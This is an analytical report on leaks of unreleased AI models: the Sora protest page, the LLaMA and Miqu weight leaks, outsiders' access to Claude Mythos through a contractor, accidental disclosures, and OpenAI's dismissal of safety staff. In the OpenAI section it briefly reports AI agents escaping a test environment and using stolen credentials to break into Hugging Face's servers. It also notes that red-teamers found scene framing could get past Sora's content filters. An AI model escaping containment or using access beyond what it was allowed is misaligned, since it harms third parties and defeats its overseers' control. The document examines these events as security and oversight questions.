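Visitors could make high-definition clips of up to ten seconds at up to 1080p. Elwes says they made 217 before OpenAI ended access, or about one every 50 seconds. Together, the clips would run for at most 36 minutes, and the number of requests was about 0.04% of the number the early users had made themselves. The count comes from the protesters, but it fits the long queue that TechCrunch encountered.

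At least some safeguards probably still applied. Most of the clips people posted carried OpenAI's watermark, and every request went through OpenAI's servers, where the company could run its filters. The artist who wrote for Domus found the filters so strict that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, and Elwes also complained of heavy restrictions on the early access programme. However, nobody seems to have tested how well the filters worked on the public page.

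OpenAI was still improving the filters at the time, and red-teamers worked with successive versions from September into December. They found, for example, that setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world made it easier to get sexual content, until OpenAI added further protections. OpenAI doesn't say when it added them, so it's unclear whether the weakness was present on 26 November. Red-teamers also found gaps in the filters for uploaded images, which can be used to make fake videos of real people. The public page took written descriptions, and TechCrunch and The Decoder don't mention uploads in their accounts of it.

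The page weakened OpenAI's control over individual users. Strangers all used the testers' tokens, so OpenAI could not identify these users from its account records. It also could not enforce the minimum age of 18 that it set at launch.

TechCrunch, Goldman and The Decoder describe people trying out Sora and posting the results, and report no harmful videos. Someone could have made one and kept it private, but this is less likely because few clips were generated. Leaking Sora was also less dangerous than leaking a hacking model would be. OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or in acting autonomously. It identified impersonation, misinformation and manipulation as the main dangers.

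Sora's lead over public tools was also shrinking. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* says Sora was far ahead of other video generators in February, but Kling, Runway and others had since begun to catch up.

On 9 December, 13 days after the protest, OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes the released version as Sora Turbo, a faster model than the one OpenAI had shown in February. The code behind the protest page suggests that visitors had been using a turbo version too. Customers could make videos of up to 20 seconds, twice the protest page's limit. The leak therefore gave most people something they could soon have bought, although OpenAI did not initially offer Sora in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

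If the page had stayed up until the release, the exposure would have lasted 13 days. OpenAI cut that by about 99%. This was easier than usual because the protesters wanted publicity and announced what they had done. A tester who quietly gave a token to a friend might have gone unnoticed until launch.

The protest's code also revealed the existence of the turbo version, several preset styles and different modes of operation. This was probably of some interest to competitors, but OpenAI announced much of it within two weeks.

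The early access programme continued, with red-teaming running into December. OpenAI's *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025) shows that the company was still presenting its early testers' work the following March. OpenAI ended the Sora product in April 2026.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers at universities, government bodies, civil society organisations and industrial laboratories. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says Meta would approve applicants case by case, under a licence that allowed research but not commercial use. Meta argued that without full access to such models, researchers could not properly study how the models work or fix problems such as bias and false statements.

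On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People then shared them over BitTorrent, where users download files from one another's computers, so no single company can take them down. CyberScoop reports that someone asked Meta to add the unauthorised link to its page for LLaMA's code, posting the request on the page itself. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put the model on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

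In its first statement, on 6 March, Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would continue to share its models with approved researchers, but it did not fully confirm the leak (Nellis, 2023, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). It refused to answer questions from The Verge about where the files had come from or whether they were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who had the official version, compared it with the leaked files and found that they matched.

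In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download LLaMA. Meta described this as unauthorised distribution of material it owned. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories (collections of files) because other users had already made hundreds of copies of the project. The notice had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded the model.

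Meta has not publicly identified who leaked LLaMA. An approved researcher may have passed on the files, but Meta's phrase about circumventing the approval process would also fit an outsider who obtained them under false pretences. The case is therefore good evidence that weights can leak within a week of distribution to selected researchers, but weaker evidence that a trusted recipient will leak them.

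In a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that the company should have expected the leak, given how few protections it had put in place. They feared that spammers and other criminals would use LLaMA, and pointed out that it would write a message from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they listed were milder. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot from it, which they withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers.

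The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had been similarly sceptical about the predicted wave of malicious use. The Verge quoted them in the week after the leak as saying that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. That was too early to rule out harm from LLaMA. Any harm would also have been hard to document later, because people who ran the model on their own computers left no records with Meta.

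### Miqu

On about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. On one test it came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. People wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantised". Quantising a model stores its weights less precisely, so it takes up less space and runs on cheaper computers.

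Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was theirs. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him attributing the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had retrained Llama 2 to make the model so that it could start working with a few selected customers quickly. Mistral considered the model old by the time of the leak, and Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly".

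This is the most direct evidence that someone with legitimate early access leaked weights, because the developer itself said so. However, it is one company's account, and Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee. He said the leaked copy was watermarked. If each customer's copy carried a different watermark, it could have identified the source, but Mensch did not say that it had. Watermarks may also discourage leaks, but they can't retrieve leaked files.

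Mistral apparently had no plans to have the model removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch instead edited the description of the leaked files to suggest that the person who posted them "might consider attribution". The change appears in the history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, where the files were still available ten months later.

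Removing the files would have achieved little anyway. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion attached to the files on Hugging Face, one user asked the site to take them down out of respect for Mistral. Others replied that they would upload them again or share them over BitTorrent. The largest of the three files was 48.8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

People also built new models from the leaked one. One of them, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, combines overlapping sections of Miqu into a larger model and was still available in August 2026. Its description states that it contains leaked weights. To contain the leak, Mistral would have had to track down models like this as well as copies of the original.

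### Why OpenAI could stop the leak and the others could not

The protesters' page relied on OpenAI's servers, so every visitor lost access at once when the company stopped accepting the tokens. People who had downloaded LLaMA or Miqu could keep running the model without anything further from Meta or Mistral.

| | Sora | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of leak | 26 November 2024 | 3 March 2023 | About 28 January 2024 |
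| What leaked | Use of the model through testers' tokens | Weights | Quantised weights |
| Source | About 20 invited artists | Not publicly identified | Employee of an early customer, according to Mistral |
| Developer's response | Suspended all artists' access | Sent takedown requests | Suggested attribution |
| Result | Access ended after about three hours | Copies remained in circulation | Copies remained in circulation |

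Copies of LLaMA and Miqu became less valuable mainly because better models replaced them. Meta launched Llama 2 in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, and let most businesses use it freely. The larger Miqu model's creator recommends Mistral's newer official models instead, and the model had only 28 downloads in the month before it was checked in August 2026. Developers can't rely on newer models to make a dangerous leaked model harmless, because an old model that can find security flaws remains a threat to anyone who hasn't fixed them.

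The senators asked Meta whether it had considered keeping the weights on its own servers. That would have limited research, because an ordinary API gives researchers little chance to examine and modify a model directly. Testers like the Sora artists only needed to make videos, so there was no reason to give them the weights.

### How often testers leak

Selection and confidentiality agreements evidently do not stop every leak. OpenAI had chosen its artists and Mistral its early customers. The Sora group acted on a grievance, and Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm, so checks designed to find criminals or foreign spies would probably have missed both. But leakers who act for money or for a government have more reason to hide, so their absence from these cases doesn't mean they are rare.

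These cases cannot be used to calculate a leak rate, because programmes that end without incident rarely make the news. If Sora's early access programme were the only one ever run, one leak among its 300 recipients would suggest a rate of about 0.33% per recipient. If 99 other programmes of the same size had ended without a leak, the rate would be about 0.003%, but news coverage of the Sora protest would look the same.

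Even within one programme, the leak rate depends on what one counts. Counting each of the roughly 20 protesters as a separate leak gives nearly 7%, about 20 times the rate from counting a single joint action. The single count is more accurate because the artists planned the leak together and opened one page. Their coordination also violates the simple leak model's assumption that recipients act independently. Artists who shared a complaint about pay became more likely to leak together, and adding more such artists could have strengthened the group as well as adding individual risks.

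The number of recipients is often unknown too. OpenAI published an approximate figure for Sora, but Mistral mentioned only a few selected customers. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved for LLaMA and how it had vetted them. Without that number, it is unclear whether the model leaked from a group of dozens or thousands.

Leaks that never become public distort the picture in the opposite direction. All three of these leaks became known because someone publicly posted the model or a link to it. A tester who lets a colleague use an account, or a customer who copies weights for private use, leaves no such public trace. Developers could improve the evidence by reporting how many people had early access in each programme and how many leaks they detected, including programmes with none. Those reports would still miss undetected leaks, but they would allow readers to compare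 the number of known leaks with the number of people who had access.

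## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026, a small group of people apparently used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and the model's limited release. The group kept quiet and had access for far longer than the artists who opened Sora to the public, whom OpenAI stopped within about three hours.

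Mythos was also a much more dangerous model to lose control of. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch day* reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, left it working overnight, and had complete attacks by morning. Members of the group would therefore not have needed hacking skills to do serious harm.

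### How the group got in

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for unreleased AI models. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that the group ran bots to search GitHub for clues. It got into Mythos by combining one member's work for a contractor, information from another company's data breach and a good guess.

According to a Bloomberg passage quoted in *Tymoteusz's Shortform*, the member had permission to use Anthropic's models and the software for evaluating them. The permission came from a company the member had done contract work for, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons. Gizmodo interpreted the member to be Bloomberg's anonymous source as well, which would make the main witness a participant in the events.

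The group still had to find the model's online address, which it guessed from the naming pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. It had learned details of that pattern from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI and works with several leading developers.

Mercor's own breach also began with a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a different group had compromised. The hackers allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about job candidates, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. The article adds that LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another company, Delve.

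The contractor's permission to use the model was probably more important than the data from the Mercor breach. That data helped the group work out where the model was, but a stranger with the same data would still have needed an account with access to the model. With such an account, the group might have guessed the address without the data. Tom's Hardware concludes that the breach at LiteLLM led to the one at Mercor, which led to the one at Anthropic, but the Mercor breach contributed less to the last step than this suggests.

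Anthropic had some warning, since the Mercor breach was public knowledge before the Mythos launch (Hart, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*). Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that this kind of failure was "entirely imaginable" and that the security industry had dealt with it routinely for 20 years. Anthropic had also already had one lapse involving Mythos, whose existence first became public through a store of documents the company had left unsecured.

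A less predictable address would have protected the model only until someone found it. Checking whether each account may use that particular model is a better protection. In this case, either Anthropic's systems made no such check or the contractor's account passed it.

Anthropic has not said whether the contractor's company was meant to have Mythos. If it was, the company was an unannounced early recipient, and the failure was that one of its workers gave friends access. If it wasn't, an account approved for other models also gave access to Mythos, and workers at other suppliers might have been able to use it too. The second possibility is more worrying because it would mean Anthropic did not know how many people could reach the model.

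### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group claimed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through a third-party vendor environment, but did not confirm that anyone had got in. Most other details come from Bloomberg's source, as the table below shows. The table also draws on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which gives a fuller summary of Bloomberg's story.

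| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The reported access went through a supplier's environment | Anthropic | Company statement |
| There was no sign of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on Anthropic's systems | Anthropic | Company statement, early in the investigation |
| The group had used Mythos regularly since 7 April | Bloomberg's source | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
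| It had not used Mythos for hacking | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| It could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model when it spoke to Bloomberg. It is weaker evidence of when the access began, and it can't show what members did with the model at other times.

The source said the group was curious about new models and did not want to cause havoc. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that members had been building simple websites. Hacking tasks might have alerted Anthropic and ended the group's access, so members also had a selfish reason to avoid them. This makes the source's claim more believable than good intentions alone would. However, a member who had used the model for hacking would have had good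 reason to hide it from the others and from Bloomberg.

If the group could use other unreleased models, the problem was wider than Mythos and may have begun earlier. An existing route into Anthropic's systems would help explain how the group reached Mythos on its first day. But the claim comes from a member of a club that hunts for unreleased models, who might exaggerate, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

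It is also unclear who ran the system that the group entered. The Next Web describes a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a supplier, and blames the supplier's security and the governance of the model equally. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an Agence France-Presse story published by Daily Sabah, instead describes a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside suppliers. If Anthropic ran that system, it was responsible for deciding which accounts could open which models. Anthropic's phrase "one of our third-party vendor environments" fits either description.

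### How the investigation ended

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome. In late April, according to the technology news site VKTR, it had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic could presumably have closed the contractor's account soon afterwards, but there is no public date for the closure.

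The exposure window was therefore at least 14 days. Public release might not have ended it, because Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported on 28 May that the company expected to offer comparable models to all customers, with stronger safeguards. The first of these, Fable 5, came out in the second week of June, about nine weeks after the group got in. Its safeguards were meant to prevent hacking, so anyone who still had access to the restricted model might have kept an advantage there.

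### Whether monitoring noticed anything

Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, which should have let it stop unauthorised users, especially when so few people were supposed to have access. Anthropic has not said whether its monitoring raised an alarm. The public evidence suggests that there was no alarm or that nobody acted on one, because the group could still demonstrate the model two weeks after getting in, and Anthropic said it was responding to a report.

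In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams argues that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, failing to watch closely for unusual use would be wildly irresponsible. To Williams, the lapse suggests that Anthropic was holding the model back more because it lacked computing capacity than because it feared misuse.

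The criticism of the monitoring is fair, but the conclusion about motives doesn't follow from it, because a company can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still protect it badly. Evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity in April would be a better test of Williams's theory. If the company could easily have served millions of customers, the theory would be wrong.

The lapse is also weaker evidence of how Anthropic would have handled an attacker. A request to build a website looks harmless, and it would have come through the account of someone who had permission to evaluate models. It would have contained nothing for a hacking classifier to flag. A search for flaws in a bank's software from the same account might have set off an alarm within minutes, or it might have gone undetected, since evaluators and Glasswing partners make such requests legitimately.

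Catching the group would have required monitoring who was using the model as well as what they asked for. Summer Fowler, another specialist IANS consulted, recommends credentials that expire quickly and logs that record who got in, which model they used and why. If the contractor had no assignment to test the model, any use of it through the contractor's account would have been a useful warning sign. So would several people using one worker's credentials.

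### Whether anyone else got in

Some commentators think hostile governments must have reached Mythos too. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, was more cautious. She told Hart that the case showed how many people might be able to get in without much technical skill, and that some of those who would want access have a great deal of money.

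Hüsch's version is easier to defend. A government that can bribe or hack a contractor can probably do what this group did. But the group happened to include someone with the right permission, and a government would have had to find such a person or steal their credentials. The case is a good reason to think it more likely that a state had access, but it doesn't show that one did.

Stronger evidence could come from Anthropic's logs, if they show other accounts using Mythos from unexpected places, or from an intelligence agency, if it identifies the intruder. It could also come from attacks on flaws that Mythos had found and defenders had not yet fixed. Mosk's comparison of technology firms found no detected attacks of this kind on the additional flaws that Glasswing partners disclosed.

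A report in June seemed to support Lindner. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited one anonymous source who said the US government had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used it. It was unclear which group officials had in mind or how it had got in. Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly attributed the restrictions instead to someone finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their discussions about the restrictions.

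Later reporting by WIRED concerned a company to which Anthropic had deliberately given access. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials and triggered Anthropic crisis*, US officials were worried about SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company and Glasswing partner. The White House told Anthropic to end the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's Mythos export controls* reports that SK Telecom had only seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The officials were mainly concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in China.

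SK Telecom joined Glasswing in early June, about six weeks after Bloomberg exposed the Discord group. If SK Telecom was the company that prompted the government's suspicion, that suspicion does not support Lindner's claim about intruders in April, because it concerned whether Anthropic had chosen a suitable partner.

FutureSearch's *China-linked entity obtained Mythos access* puts the probability that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access before the order of 12 June at roughly 20%. This unsigned estimate treats SK Telecom's access as nearly certain, so much of it depends on whether the company counts as China-linked. Suspected Chinese groups had previously breached SK Telecom, but the estimate considers it unlikely that Chinese hackers could have used the company's account, since SK Telecom had the model for only a few days. The estimate does not address the contractor's route,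 so it helps little in judging whether a government used a similar route in April.

### An ordinary supplier failure

Other commentators saw the case as an ordinary security failure. Jeff Brown, also speaking to IANS, called it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume", because the group had relied on a contractor, shared credentials and a predictable address. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed at its weakest link before the model's abilities became an issue. Varadarajan has a commercial interest, because Acalvio sells technology for setting traps for intruders inside a network, an approach Varadarajan recommends in Security Magazine.

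The public evidence supports this account of the cause fairly well, since nobody has suggested that the group broke Anthropic's encryption or tricked the model. The evidence that no harm resulted is weaker. Anthropic's finding that the activity did not spread concerns only its own systems, and someone could use Mythos to attack another company without affecting those systems.

Logs of the group's requests could largely settle the question, because they would show whether members only built websites and perhaps whether they had shared the credentials more widely. Anthropic or its supplier may hold such logs, but evidence of misuse would embarrass both, so an independent reviewer would be more convincing. Logs that showed no misuse would clear only this group, and even an ordinary failure by the supplier could have let in someone more dangerous.

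### How many people could reach the model

Anthropic described the limited release as going to organisations, though Tech Brew notes that no full public list of them existed. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at these organisations probably had access, and therefore considered a leak nearly inevitable.

Lindner's number is a guess, but a programme with few organisations can still give many people access. Suppose 50 organisations each give the model to 40 employees, for a total of 2,000 people, and each person independently has a 0.01% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%. If each organisation doubles its number of users, the chance rises to about 33%. A developer that limits the number of organisations but not the number of users therefore has only partial control over the risk.

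Even this larger count would not have included the person who let the Discord group in, because the group got in through a company that evaluated Anthropic's models, not through a Glasswing partner. Agence France-Presse reports that Anthropic works with a small number of outside suppliers on model development. AI companies often use contractors to test models, according to the Australian Financial Review, as quoted in Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Suppliers can also fail in other ways, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four incidents to tests that a single evaluation partner had built.

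The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, but Tech Brew reports that Anthropic had not given it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical computer systems in the United States. A hobby group therefore got the model before one of the main agencies responsible for the kind of defence that Glasswing was meant to support.

Publicity may also have increased the risk. Tim Mackey, who works on supplier risk at the software security firm Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had effectively challenged outsiders to get in. This is plausible, since people learn from an announcement that there is something worth finding. But the group was already looking for unreleased models, and if its claim about the others is true, it didn't need an announcement to find them.

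Anthropic's security requirements for the partners that joined Glasswing in June could reduce the chance of a leak at a bank or a phone company. Similar requirements could have stopped the Discord group only if Anthropic had applied them to the companies that test its models and to the workers those companies hire.

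## Disclosure of what unreleased models can do

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal files publicly accessible, including some that described Claude Mythos. The public therefore learned about the model before Anthropic announced it and before the Discord group gained access to it. The files didn't let anyone use Mythos, but leaks of information alone can still help rivals, attackers and traders. The public can also learn things from them that it has good reason to know.

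### Leaks that needed no outside tester

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* attributes the exposure to a settings mistake in Anthropic's web content management system, which made uploaded files public by default. After Fortune reported the exposure, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and said it was much better at reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Internal documents called it the company's most powerful model to date.

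Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had a stronger model, roughly what it was good at, and that customers were already trying it. This could have affected their launch plans, but it would have helped them much less to build a similar model, since none of it explained how to do so.

The files probably gave the Discord group little help beyond more time to prepare, because Anthropic had already announced the model by the time the group's members say they gained access.

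The exposure may have helped Anthropic, because its confirmation also served as advertising, but the company lost control of the timing. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest releases to suit their planned stock market listings, so the date of an announcement had commercial value.

The same article mentions a leak at OpenAI. The company had reportedly finished the first main stage of training a model codenamed Spud, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the model could "really accelerate the economy". Someone at OpenAI or close to it presumably passed on these internal remarks.

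An exposure at OpenAI the following month is less certain. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that several unreleased models, including GPT-5.5, briefly appeared in the menu of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some users apparently sent GPT-5.5 requests before OpenAI removed it, which would make this a leak of access as well. One user said it took three minutes to fix a problem that had already taken up four hours. The report relies on a screenshot and posts on X, which are weak evidence of how well the model worked or how many people used it. Some users suspected a publicity stunt. If the posts are accurate, the exposure was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two days later.

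Errors like these provide a baseline for judging early access. A tester who reveals that a model exists does little extra harm if the developer was about to reveal it by mistake, so early access adds less risk when the developer is more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the developer reveals a secret by mistake before launch, and an independent 10% chance that a tester reveals it. The chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%, so early access adds 7 percentage points rather than 10.

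### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager on its safety team, Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's anonymous source said some of the details were about how OpenAI's systems are built.

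OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that after the researchers published a reply on 8 October, the company repeated that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

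The dispute partly concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

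According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, including a number of violations. The company did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

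Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given Wang access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. The system mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

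Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that their reasoning can be inspected for signs of bad behaviour. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

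Wang's explanation doesn't fit the first reports well, because opening an email inside the company isn't the same as giving information to an outside group. Either Bloomberg's source described the accusations too broadly, or OpenAI has accused Wang of something she has not mentioned. The letter also refers to rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the three say OpenAI never raised with them.

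### What remains unknown about the information and the group

Later reports made it less clear which outside group was involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation separate from METR, so the outside group in the first reports could be METR, Redwood or another organisation. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the case.

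Disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time, which makes it hard for a company to check what its staff told an outsider. OpenAI could reasonably worry about this, but many people use the setting out of habit, and using it doesn't show that anyone revealed a secret. If OpenAI's rules required staff to keep messages about their work, using the setting might have broken those rules whatever the messages contained. That would support the company's claim of a policy breach.

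The lawmakers asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The dismissed employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle information? | Yes, according to its investigation | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
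| Were the rules clear? | The policies were clear | OpenAI was still developing policies for the investigation |
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Breach of trust | Balesni blames their emphasis on safety |
| Was METR the reason? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him so |

Both sides could be describing the same conversations. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information but no clear rule about what METR needed to know for an unprecedented investigation. To explain how AI agents escaped from a test, an investigator might well have to learn how the company built the test and the model. An employee could consider it part of the job to share details that the company considered secret.

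The three had publicly criticised the industry, and in some cases OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post by Korbak on 11 September saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. The previous day, Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. OpenAI tolerated these posts, which is some evidence that it did not dismiss the two for speaking publicly. But it dismissed them about three weeks later, and it might object more to private cooperation with outsiders than to posts on X. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

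The written policies in force at the time, any surviving messages, and any record of what OpenAI authorised METR to see would help settle the dispute. An independent reviewer could compare them without publishing the secrets. Until someone does, the case is weak evidence about leaks through evaluators. Nobody has publicly accused METR of passing on what it learned, and OpenAI says its own staff broke the rules.

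It's also unclear whether the information concerned an unreleased model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the same week news of the dismissals broke. Details of either model would fit Bloomberg's description.

### How much design details could be worth to a rival

If the accusation about system design is true, the possible harm is greater than that from the Mythos files. Suppose a rival is considering five equally promising methods, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. On average, it finds the right method on the third try, after six months. A leak that identifies the method would cut this to two months.

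The saving is smaller if the rival can test several methods at once, and larger if each test takes a lot of computing power. A detail that an evaluator learns saves competitors time only if the evaluator passes it on, perhaps without meaning to.

One leak about Astra's design reached the public. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release the model, The Information reported concerns about how well people could monitor it. Korbak and colleagues say they were not the source and don't know who was.

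They also say they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on designs that people cannot monitor. They don't explain how, but presumably a company will be less willing to give up such designs if it thinks a rival has gained an advantage from them. The letter quotes an OpenAI colleague's public wish to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures", and a leak suggesting that the race has begun could make it harder to stop.

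A leak about a safety problem can make the problem worse by revealing the design to rivals. But users and regulators have an interest in knowing if a company is about to release a model that is harder to monitor. Whether the leak does more harm than good depends on whether rivals already knew about the design. If they did, they learned little from the article, and the public gained most of the new information.

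### Testers and staff who take their concerns elsewhere

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast about AI, has described a similar dispute from a tester's side. In November 2023, he said on X and on the podcast that he had spent about two months in 2022 testing an early version of GPT-4 and had come to think OpenAI's safety testing was inadequate. He discussed this with others, including an OpenAI board member who had not yet used the model. By his account, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme for being indiscreet.

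OpenAI had a legitimate interest in keeping GPT-4 secret, and a tester who talks to friends about an unreleased model puts that secrecy at risk. Talking to a board member is different, because the board is supposed to supervise the company. If Labenz's account is complete, OpenAI lost a critical tester over conversations that caused no known harm. His public account revealed little that could help a rival, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months earlier.

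Labenz lost only his access, whereas Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs. In both cases, most of the detail comes from the people OpenAI removed. They have a reason to present themselves well, but they have also made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict.

OpenAI had fired staff over alleged leaks before. In 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, cites one person with knowledge of the situation and says it was unclear what the two had leaked.

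All five of these employees had worked on safety, which might suggest that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics. It might also be because safety researchers work with outside organisations more than most staff do, and so have more opportunities to break the rules, or because journalists are probably more likely to report their dismissal. Comparing these cases with similar breaches by staff in other departments would be a better test, but OpenAI has not published such records.

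### Using early knowledge for private gain

People who know about a model before release can also make money from what they know, for example in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a company releases a model by Friday. An employee who knows that the launch is on Thursday can buy 2,500 contracts for $1,000 and receive $2,500. The $1,500 profit comes from people who did not have the same information.

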